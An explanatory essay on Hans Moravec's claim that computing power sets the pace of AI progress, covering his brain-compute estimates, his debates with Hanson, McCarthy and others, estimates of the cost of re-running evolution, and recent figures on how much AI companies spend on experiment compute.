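# Trial and error, computing power and the pace of AI progress

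## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people use their intelligence for, such as seeing, planning, talking and handling objects. Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about what limits progress. One answer is that nobody can work out in advance what a capable system has to look like inside, so its builders must use computing power to try many designs and keep the ones that work. If that is right, when the first capable AI systems and robots arrive depends on how much computing power researchers can afford, and a few more brilliant researchers would not bring the date forward by much.

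The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued this since 1976. The usual phrase for it comes from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, printed as Hanson's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec called computing power the "pacing factor" for AI, meaning the input whose growth sets the speed of progress while the others keep up.

Defenders of this view use "early systems" to mean the first ones that work at all, which may be clumsy and wasteful. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) expected "inefficient kludges" (ugly makeshifts) that would help with their own improvement. He compared them to early aeroplanes. A crude shape flies if its engine is strong enough, and its builders then learn about lift and turbulence by flying it. Showing years later that an elegant program does the same job on a small computer therefore doesn't refute the view. A better counterexample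 would be a first success that somebody reasoned out, with few trials, on machines that had been available for years.

### Three claims that travel together

People on both sides often treat three claims as one. The *requirement* claim is that a capable system needs a certain amount of compute (computing power, or the total calculation used for a task) to run or to train. The *discovery* claim is that finding the system's design takes many experiments, which also use compute. The *forecast* claim is that one can therefore use the growth of compute to predict when the system will arrive.

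In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take 10⁸ MIPS, or 100 million million instructions per second. Even if that figure were exactly right, a builder would not know how many designs would fail before one worked. Hanson pressed Moravec on this point, writing that a model of progress has to include the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. Moravec had offered only a very loose upper limit on the number of trials, taken from the history of evolution.

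One can accept the compute requirement without accepting the discovery claim. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the same debate, guessed that an engineer could already build an affordable machine as powerful as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and use it for more than chess. If so, he concluded, the hardware for human-level AI existed and the rest was "a small matter of programming", an ironic phrase programmers use for work that is long and difficult. Moravec's estimate for Deep Blue was lower, at about 3 million MIPS, or roughly a thirtieth of the requirement. If the hardware exists but the program does not, the growth of compute can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, unless the programming itself has to wait for more compute, as the discovery claim holds.

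Other combinations are also possible. A finished system might run on a laptop even if it took a warehouse of computers to find. Or the requirement and the discovery claim could both be true and the forecast could still fail, because nobody knows how many experiments remain or because the money for bigger computers runs out.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that the required hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. This date for hardware becomes a date for AI only with the further premise, stated in the same abstract, that AI machines tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

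### Units, and what the compute is for

MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the computers available to AI researchers ran at about 1 MIPS for decades. The unit is rough. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, objected that a machine's MIPS figure depends heavily on its architecture and on the test program, so comparisons between very different systems may mean little. Moravec answered that the standard test suites usually agree to within a factor of two. That is good enough for comparing ordinary computers when an estimate aims only at the right power of ten, but Sandberg's objection still applies to comparisons between a computer and a brain.

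Current work on AI mostly counts FLOP instead. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number, and researchers add them up over a whole training run. MIPS measures a computer's speed, while a FLOP count measures the total amount of computation. The corresponding measure of speed is FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Any computer with enough memory can eventually complete a given number of FLOP, so a FLOP requirement is a constraint only when there is a deadline or a budget.

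*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a simple formula to convert FLOP into money. A GPU is a kind of chip used to train many AI systems.

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is at the low end of the research group Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 25% utilisation, it would take about 11 million GPU-hours, or 47 days on 10,000 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $22 million.

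OpenAI has also reported its computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, which can understate growth because newer chips tend to do more calculation per watt. That figure rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeenfold over the same two years.

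A company can use the same chips to run a finished system for customers (called inference), to train a system it plans to release, or to experiment by training and testing small or throwaway versions to learn which ideas work. The discovery claim is about the computing power used for experiments, or experiment compute.

Experiments seem to take a large share of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu looked at how much of that spending went to the final training runs of released models at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 (roughly $500 million out of $5 billion), 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

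The remainder includes unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces, as well as experiments. It is also a share of spending, not of computation. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual FLOP than of the spending, because failed jobs and waiting leave chips idle more often during experiments. The OpenAI figures also rest partly on projections in documents that the company showed to investors. Even so, these companies appear to spend several times as much on finding out what to build as on building it. That fits the discovery claim but doesn't prove it, since a company that pays for thousands of experiments might have managed with fewer.

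Outsiders can't directly track how much compute AI companies use for experiments. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers and an estimated 66% or more on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Neither split separates experiments from the training of released models. The size of a released model doesn't indicate experiment compute either. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5 broke this pattern, though OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, the year GPT-5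 came out.

### Trial and error by people and by machines

"Trial and error" can mean researchers trying out methods and dropping the ones that fail, or a machine trying things such as moves, plans or answers while it runs or trains. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Chess programs have relied on both trial and error and computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, attributed the success of chess machines to a handful of good ideas that researchers had culled from a larger number by trial and error, to stored openings and endings and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the move sequences a machine could explore. Researchers culled the ideas once and later programmers could copy the result, but a program has to search through moves afresh in every game, so the computing power for that search is part of its requirement.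 When a chess program plays better on a faster computer, that is evidence about what the program needs to run, but very little evidence about how many programs its developers had to write first.

Reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, is also trial and error, but inside the machine. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Denain and Wu note that this training relies heavily on running the model, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. Someone still has to choose the task, the scoring rule and the learning method, perhaps after rejecting several others, and the discovery claim is about that choice. The distinction is less clear when AI systems propose and run experiments on AI methods, but this work still counts as discovery because it produces a new method rather than a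 move in a game.

### A thousand ideas

Suppose a field has a thousand ideas to test and has the budget to test ten in the first year. If the budget stays the same, testing them all takes 100 years. If the budget instead grows smoothly, doubling every year, the field has tested 10 × (2ᵗ − 1) ideas after t years, and it reaches a thousand in about 6.7 years. Roughly half of the tests take place in the final year.

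Then someone has an insight, meaning an idea that narrows the candidates before anyone tries them, and it rules out nine tenths of them, leaving a hundred. Trying those takes ten years under the constant budget and about 3.5 years under the doubling budget, so the insight saves ninety years in the first case and a little over three in the second.

| Budget for tests | Years for 1,000 ideas | Years for 100 ideas | Years saved by the insight |
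| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Doubles yearly | 6.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Quadruples yearly | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The bottom row is more realistic than it looks, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. But the share going to R&D fell in 2025, so the computing power available for experiments probably grew more slowly.

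If the compute budget doubles every year, an insight that rules out nine tenths of the candidate ideas saves about 3.3 years, because that is how long the budget takes to grow tenfold. The saving is almost the same whether the list holds ten thousand ideas or a million. For the same reason, a forecaster who guesses the length of the list ten times too low will be only about three years out, whereas under a constant budget the forecast would be wrong by a factor of ten. Both results depend on compute continuing to grow. If the growth stopped, a good insight could again save decades.

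The example assumes that every test costs the same. If the cost of a test doubled every year along with the budget, the search would again take a hundred years, so the result depends heavily on whether new methods need ever larger tests. The example also assumes that the right idea is on the list, since no amount of testing will find an idea that nobody has thought of. The times are worst cases. A single right idea would turn up on average halfway down the list, after 50 years with a constant budget or 5.7 with a doubling one.

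A simple insight, such as which method a rival used, rules out candidates just as well as a profound one. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders should therefore need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this suggestion and Z.ai's 12.3% does not clearly fit it, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Who holds what

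Moravec argues that computing power determines the pace of AI progress, because engineers will find the designs by trial and error once their machines are powerful enough.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's doctoral adviser, thought that ideas were missing. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he believed that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough.

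According to Hanson, many AI researchers of the 1990s blamed slow progress on the large amount of knowledge that programs lacked and that someone would have to encode in them.

The newest position is that AI systems that do research could speed up progress even without more computers. Anthropic's plans partly fit this position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, sums up its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve AI systems. But by Mowshowitz's count, the company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, so it still expects computing power to matter.

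## Moravec's case that computing power sets the pace

Moravec came to his view as a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, while working on computer vision programs that interpret camera images. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least ten seconds to run one simple filter over a small picture, and a person does far more than that with every glance. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, dated May 1976, he set out what he thought was holding AI back, starting with a discussion of animals.

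### Evolution as a search

Intelligent behaviour has evolved more than once, which Moravec took as a sign that it may be easier to build than people assume. Vertebrates and molluscs share an ancestor something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves. Yet in a Jacques Cousteau film he described, an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl and retreats to its lair several times, then comes out, wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Moravec also cited birds, most of which beat every mammal except the higher primates at certain learning tests, using brain regions that mammals lack.

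Evolution produced these animals by trying many variants, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines of descent. Moravec thought technology advances by essentially the same process, but much faster, because people can predict how simple cases will turn out and can share ideas.

Blind search gets expensive very quickly, though. Take a device with twelve parts and ten options for each part. Somebody who tests only complete devices faces 10¹² designs. Somebody who builds it in four stages of three parts each has 10³ combinations to try at each stage, or 4,000 in all. In general, n parts with k options each give

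all at once: kⁿ trials

in s equal stages: s × k^(n/s) trials, plus planning

Moravec noted that the planning term grows exponentially with the number of stages, but it stays small in this example. Even with ten options for each of the four stages, planning would add 10,000 trials, for a total of 14,000. Working in stages gives a clumsier result, which will probably use more parts and run less efficiently than the best possible design. He thought this was also true of evolution, which built up from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals.

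Working in stages saves effort only if each stage can be judged before the later ones exist. A combination lock gives no sign that the first three digits are right, so nobody can crack one in stages. In evolution, the sign was whether each intermediate animal survived and bred. An AI researcher needs an equivalent, such as a vision program that is useful before anyone has built the rest of the robot.

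### Poor aeroplanes and quick programs

In Moravec's argument, computing power substitutes for careful design. He observed that a program was easier to write in Lisp, a favourite language of AI researchers, than in machine code. But when the computer interpreted the Lisp line by line, the program needed 10 to 100 times as much computing. With computing power to spare, a researcher can test an idea with the inefficient program and move on to the next, instead of working for months to make the program efficient before finding out whether the idea was any good.

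Moravec believed that AI researchers of the 1970s were stuck in this position. They knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but could not run them, so they looked for methods that needed less computing power, without evidence that such methods existed. With more power they could test rival schemes against each other, and the results would often suggest improvements. They would also get better tools, such as compilers that produce efficient code automatically and stronger versions of MACSYMA, a program that did algebra and calculus. Those tools would speed up the next round of experiments.

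Moravec makes the same point by comparing AI with early aircraft. People already knew from birds, bats and insects that flight was possible, but Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for its weight, which Moravec says makes flying "heartbreakingly" difficult. Once builders had strong engines and bad aeroplanes to learn from, their aircraft far surpassed birds within a few decades.

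Moravec thought AI researchers experimented too little, and he blamed snobbery. He complained that many of the field's most influential people wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, and believed that once they found the laws of intelligence, building an intelligent machine would be trivial. He wondered where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building anything. "AI needs a stronger experimental base," he wrote, and he pointed to physics, aeronautics and meteorology as fields that had recognised how badly they needed computers.

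Moravec applied this to his own work too. Much of the essay is a design for linking thousands of processors into one machine. He expected the design to look naive as soon as anyone had used a working version, so he recommended building one of moderate size, even with mistakes in it, rather than simulating it on an existing computer.

### The retina as a measuring stick

The 1976 essay makes a first estimate of how much power would be enough, based on vision. The human visual system seemed to perform about 10,000 simple operations a second, each covering a whole image of a million points. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided that figure by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

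In 1998 Moravec based the estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina does some processing of its own before it sends anything to the brain. It detects edges and movement at about a million places in the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs do a comparable job, and they take about 100 instructions for each detection. So

1,000,000 places × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

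The whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 10⁸ MIPS.

The method's attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to know how neurons compute. Paul Hughes, another commentator in the debate with Hanson, objected that fine structures inside each neuron might do a lot of hidden processing. Moravec replied that he had measured the output of the whole retina, so his figure already included whatever those structures contribute, unless the retina produces results that no one yet suspects.

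Anders Sandberg criticised Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain. He argued that evolution has highly optimised the retina and that its circuits are repetitive and nearly flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also thought it wrong to compare volumes, and estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that 10⁸ MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his neuron ratio lowers the estimate to between 10⁶ and 10⁷ MIPS. His separate calculation, based on the number of signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, gave a higher figure of 10¹⁰ MIPS.

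Moravec defended scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume rather than by number of neurons. Two small neurons need about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most computation out of each cubic millimetre, regardless of the number of cells. He admitted that the retina is not typical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. His figure for the brain is too high if the importance of vision has made the retina unusually refined, or too low if the need to stay transparent has limited the retina.

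Small errors in the measurements hardly matter at this level of precision. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gives the retina different dimensions, two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. If the retina is treated as a round patch, the brain is about 50,000 times as large, which halves the result. Moravec thought computing power doubled every year in the 1990s, and at that rate a factor of two amounts to one year of growth.

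Later work broadly supports Moravec's estimate but gives less weight to his method of scaling up from the retina. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions a second falls inside that range if an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP. Carlsmith relied mainly on estimates of what neurons do. He gave less weight to the retina partly because it differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how much computing it takes to reproduce all its functions. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher figures.

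All of these are estimates for running a brain-like system once somebody has the right software. Training can take far more computation. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Its designers presumably used more computation trying other designs.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that computing power sets the pace of AI progress, and that AI advanced slowly between 1960 and 1990 because AI researchers had hardly any more power to work with. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful in those years, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Many researchers had concluded from the slow progress that human-level AI was centuries away.

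| Period | Typical machine for AI research | Rough price | MIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

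The price of the PDP-10 comes from Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, and the rest from the 1998 paper. Each time hardware became cheaper, the field bought cheaper machines or more of them, so individual programs got no more power. The reasons changed from decade to decade. In the 1950s AI researchers had the largest computers of the day. Their first programs disappointed, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made the American government afraid of technological surprises, so it kept supporting AI with medium-sized machines. Support for military research fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories got by on ageing equipment. Money returned in the early 1980s, but more groups were sharing it. When workstations appeared, researchers were delighted to have their own computers instead of queuing for a shared one.

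Habit played a part too, as did the opinion of McCarthy and others that existing machines should be powerful enough. In his 2000 article Moravec explained why that opinion had seemed so natural. The first computers did the work of thousands of clerks, which made them look far more powerful than a brain. But people do arithmetic extremely badly, using tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. He estimated that the same brain, rewired as arithmetic circuits, would outperform the early computers a millionfold. Researchers in vision and robotics wanted computers to do what brains do well, so the machines looked much less powerful to them.

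After 1990, prices stopped falling and power per machine began to rise, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Within a few years computers could read text and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across whole countries mostly unaided. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The program ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, and few people would start a run that long, let alone repeat it with an improved program.

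This history supports the claim that capable programs require a lot of computing power. It is weaker evidence that researchers discover the designs through computing power. Moravec wrote of the 1990s that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting," and the seeds must be old ideas. If they started to work when faster machines arrived, somebody had already thought of them when computers ran at 1 MIPS.

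The freeze in computing power also applied to each program, not the whole field. Moravec estimated in 1976 that each person sharing a PDP-10 got about a tenth of its power, whereas a Sun-3 could belong to one person. Many more groups also had computers in the 1980s than in the 1970s. The field could therefore run far more small experiments in 1989 than in 1975, but by Moravec's account it gained little from them. To defend his claim about discovery, he needs to add that experiments at 1 MIPS were too small to show which ideas would work at 100 MIPS. That seems likely for vision, where a single image could fill the computer's memory, but it's less obvious for a program that reasons with short logical statements.

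One project of the period, Japan's Fifth Generation, had made processing speed a priority. Wlodzislaw Duch, another of the 1998 commentators, recalled that it had advertised how many logical inferences its machines could perform each second, and that "not much came out of it". Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human one, while by his estimate computers had fallen short of the human brain's power by a factor of up to a hundred million. This is a fair answer to why nobody had built a human-level machine. But Moravec also claimed that AI improves in step with hardware before it reaches human level, and if so, a large investment in speed should have produced something.

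### Reading, listening and seeing

The best support for a step-by-step link between computing power and AI progress comes from the fields Moravec knew well, such as computer vision. At 1 MIPS a program can follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it can follow a patch of grey in a complex image, as cruise missiles do, and at 100 MIPS it can follow a road. Moravec thought 1,000 MIPS would allow a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in clutter.

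Moravec based the top of the ladder on programs that already worked, but very slowly. Finding an object in a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and the same calculation would take 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS. A researcher could therefore test such a program on the slower computer, but only 24 times a day, compared with 24,000 times on the faster one. This is probably the clearest link in his work between the computing power a system needs to run and the speed at which people can improve it. The argument applies to any researcher who needs many attempts, even one as clever as a theorist.

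The history of reading machines fits his account closely. The first good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS. They used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from examples. Programs for reading handwriting, which the Post Office used to sort mail, developed in much the same way.

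Moravec noted that when a program has many adjustable numbers, a learning program sets them better than an overworked programmer does. As computers became more powerful, they ran finished designs faster and also took over part of the trial and error that people had been doing by hand, although people still chose the learning method.

Speech recognition took more than computing power. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University under Raj Reddy demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry for processing sound. That was far more power than a typical computer of the 1980s had, as Moravec's account would predict. But Reddy had started his research in the 1960s, and the program also relied on a statistical method, storing its knowledge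 of words in Markov tables, and on hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers. Because Sphinx II needed the power, the method and the recordings, its success alone can't show which of them had been delaying progress.

An insight clearly helped in Moravec's own laboratory. In the 1980s his group found a way to build maps from unreliable sensors by dividing space into cells and adding up the evidence that each cell is empty or full. Flat maps worked well. Three-dimensional maps, a thousand times richer, seemed out of reach for years, until in 1992 the group found ways to cut the computation they needed a hundredfold. In 2000 Moravec reported that a 1,000 MIPS computer could process slightly more than one camera view a second this way. Without those savings it would have needed about 100,000 MIPS. A hundredfold saving equals between six and seven years of hardware progress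 if computing power doubles every year. That is a lot for one group to gain from better programming, but the group still had to wait for 1,000 MIPS computers.

Hanson's more general objection was that vision, speech, handwriting and chess were fields many AI researchers had long avoided because they expected to lack the computing power for them. Examples from such fields will naturally show progress following the hardware. EQP is a partial answer, since proving theorems was the kind of abstract reasoning those researchers preferred, but it is only one program.

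### The median or the largest computer

Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. If progress depends on the MIPS of the median researcher, a funder could speed it up enormously by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. If it depends instead on the most powerful computer available to anyone in AI, the 1 MIPS figure for a typical machine is irrelevant, and Moravec would have to show that the best machine had not become faster either. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

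During a sabbatical in 1992 at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his map-making program onto one with 4,096 processors. The program had to keep lining up two different grids, and the processors were slow to pass data to one another, so he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it. His desktop workstation did 20 MIPS, and two workstations were cheaper and much less trouble. He said other users had the same experience, and that the Connection Machines in AI laboratories stood mostly unused. Special computers for vision each took about five years to get working properly, by which time an ordinary computer could do the same job for less.

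Most real supercomputers belonged to the nuclear weapons laboratories and to the code-breakers at the National Security Agency. According to Moravec, AI could not have afforded one even by pooling its budget, but his own figures from the 1970s suggest that pooling would have bought more computing for the same money. In *Intelligent Machines*, he put the largest scientific computers at about 100 times the speed of a PDP-10, for around $10 million. That was the price of twenty PDP-10s, so a group of laboratories could have bought one computer five times as fast as those twenty combined. Moravec conceded to Hanson that taking the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the rest would have put those few about seven years ahead, but he expected the political fallout to destroy most of the funding.

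Moravec answered that the median and maximum computing power had been nearly the same for most of AI, so the freeze was real by either measure. The Connection Machine story is good evidence for this when a program has to steer a robot in real time, but it is less convincing for experiments. Moravec mentioned that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays. Nobody can control a robot that way, because the owners need their workstations back, but it is a good way to find out which settings or methods work best.

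Hanson's questions also led Moravec to limit his claim. He agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers 100 teraops overnight. A teraop is a trillion operations a second, so 100 teraops equal 10⁸ MIPS, his figure for the human brain. He was therefore claiming that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", with many researchers at work and power growing steadily, not that enough hardware would immediately produce AI. He and Hanson went on to argue about the separate problem of how many researchers the search needs.

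### Could engineers afford evolution's trials?

A steady supply of computing power will lead to AI only if the number of trials needed is manageable. Moravec again used evolution to argue that it is. He told Hanson that evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including all the failures, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress.

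Moravec did not say how he arrived at 10¹⁸, and it looks much too low as an upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite an estimate of 10¹⁹ insects alive at any one time, and a very rough estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures in the Earth's history. Perhaps Moravec meant only our own ancestors and their close relatives. His count would then leave out the experiments in other lineages, even though he had used the intelligence of octopuses and birds to argue that the search is easy.

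Even 10¹⁸ trials would take about 32,000 years at a million trials a second. A survival experiment also takes time, because the creature has to grow, learn and cope with its surroundings. Suppose each trial simulates the one-month life of a creature as simple as a fruit fly, with 100,000 neurons, using a very simple model that needs 1,000 FLOP/s for each neuron. One life then takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 modern AI chips, with a combined peak of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would need around 800,000 years to run all 10¹⁸ trials.

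Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the whole evolutionary process. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and a billion years of evolution compressed into one year of computing. The same simple neuron model then gives 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s, and cruder and more detailed models give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Another century of improvement at the usual rate would not have closed the gap.

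Engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Much of evolution was not directed at intelligence but at matters such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Engineers using electronic computers also don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, and Moravec told Duch that researchers can cheat by "occasionally peeking" at biology. Shulman and Bostrom accept that such savings could be very large, but they could not say whether they amount to 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and whether the search is feasible depends on which it is.

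A programmer would also need computing power to simulate an environment, whereas natural evolution took place in the physical world. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulation would need to be very realistic, because an artificial setting that rewards reasoning directly might well produce intelligence faster than the savannah did. If they are wrong, the simulation would need more computing power, with no clear limit if it has to be accurate down to the microscopic level.

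Their main and more fundamental objection is that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show how hard intelligence is to evolve. In the 1977 essay, Moravec had written that if evolution has made something, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. This reasoning is sound for wings, because people could have existed on a planet without birds, so the presence of birds is evidence of how hard flight is to evolve. But nobody can observe that intelligent observers failed to evolve on their own planet. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who asked how hard it is to evolve would be living on a planet where it had evolved.

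How much this damages the argument depends on an unsettled problem in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, there will be ten people, each alone in a room, and if it lands tails, there will be a thousand. Someone who wakes up in one of the rooms has to judge how the coin landed. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, one reasons as if one were a random member of the group that exists. Waking up is then no evidence about the coin, since there would be people in rooms either way. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

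Under that second rule, Moravec's argument holds up, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers. But the rule favors such universes so strongly that it would outweigh even overwhelming biological evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. It also makes people certain that the universe holds infinitely many observers like them, if they gave the idea any chance to begin with. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we can't infer from the bare fact that humans evolved whether intelligence was easy to evolve, so we need other evidence.

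Observers will always find that their own line of descent led to intelligence, but they will not necessarily find clever animals on distant branches. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed complex learning after their ancestors split from ours. Moravec's opening argument, from 1976, is therefore much stronger than his 1998 figure of 10¹⁸. It rules out many ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, and Shulman and Bostrom agree that it should raise our confidence in AI.

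Shulman, in a set of slides on the subject, lists three possibilities that fit the facts about animals. The first is that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily. The second is that the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human is hard and took luck, which would explain why we know of only one species that has taken it. The third is that the luck came earlier, when the wormlike ancestor of all these animals happened to evolve a type of nervous system that is unusually easy to extend. Nervous systems of this type evolved only once. Engineers can at least copy what they know of neurons, so luck at that stage may matter less to them than luck in the step from crow to human.

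Even if evolution was not lucky, engineers might not be able to match it in a reasonable time, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence that they can must come from outside biology. Moravec offered some in 2000. He wrote that evolution's experiments had run at a roughly steady rate while brains grew exponentially, so a steady engineering effort should also be able to support exponential growth in the complexity of robots, especially as computers take over more of the design work. No "great theories or insights" would be necessary, though they would help. To measure the pace, he compared the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems with the bits of memory in large computers. Both had grown from a few hundred to tens of billions, over more than 500 million years in animals and about 60 years in computers, and Moravec concluded that people were re-evolving mind at ten million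 times the original speed. But a bigger brain lasted in evolution only if the animal could use it, while anyone can add memory to a computer without having a better program to run. The comparison measures how quickly the hardware grew, which Moravec's critics had never disputed.

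## The case that missing ideas or knowledge set the pace

By 29 May 1976, Moravec's adviser, McCarthy, had written a page of objections to his essay of 12 May. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy shared the essay's "general optimism" but doubted its conclusions. He thought that even a billion-fold increase in computing power, a thousand times what Moravec wanted, might not be enough without new ideas. He was a little less sure about vision than about intelligence in general, and said only that existing computers could "perhaps" match human sight.

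Moravec recalled in 2004 that McCarthy had joked that AI was short of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec could plot the falling price of transistors and extend the line, but nobody can predict the next Einstein that way. If McCarthy was right, the growth of computing power can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

### Two days for one picture

Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and only lacked the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own estimates to show why. They imply that human vision applies about 1,000 simple operations to each million-point image, so a PDP-10 working without shortcuts would need

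1,000 operations × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds per image

or just under two days. A newer processor, the KL-10, would cut this to 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he ought to have been able to demonstrate it.

This is a good argument, because anyone can leave a slow program running over a weekend. Moravec had a partial excuse, since a million-point image might not have fitted in the machine's memory, but a smaller picture would have needed less memory and less time. In 1976, vision research had no program that worked, even slowly.

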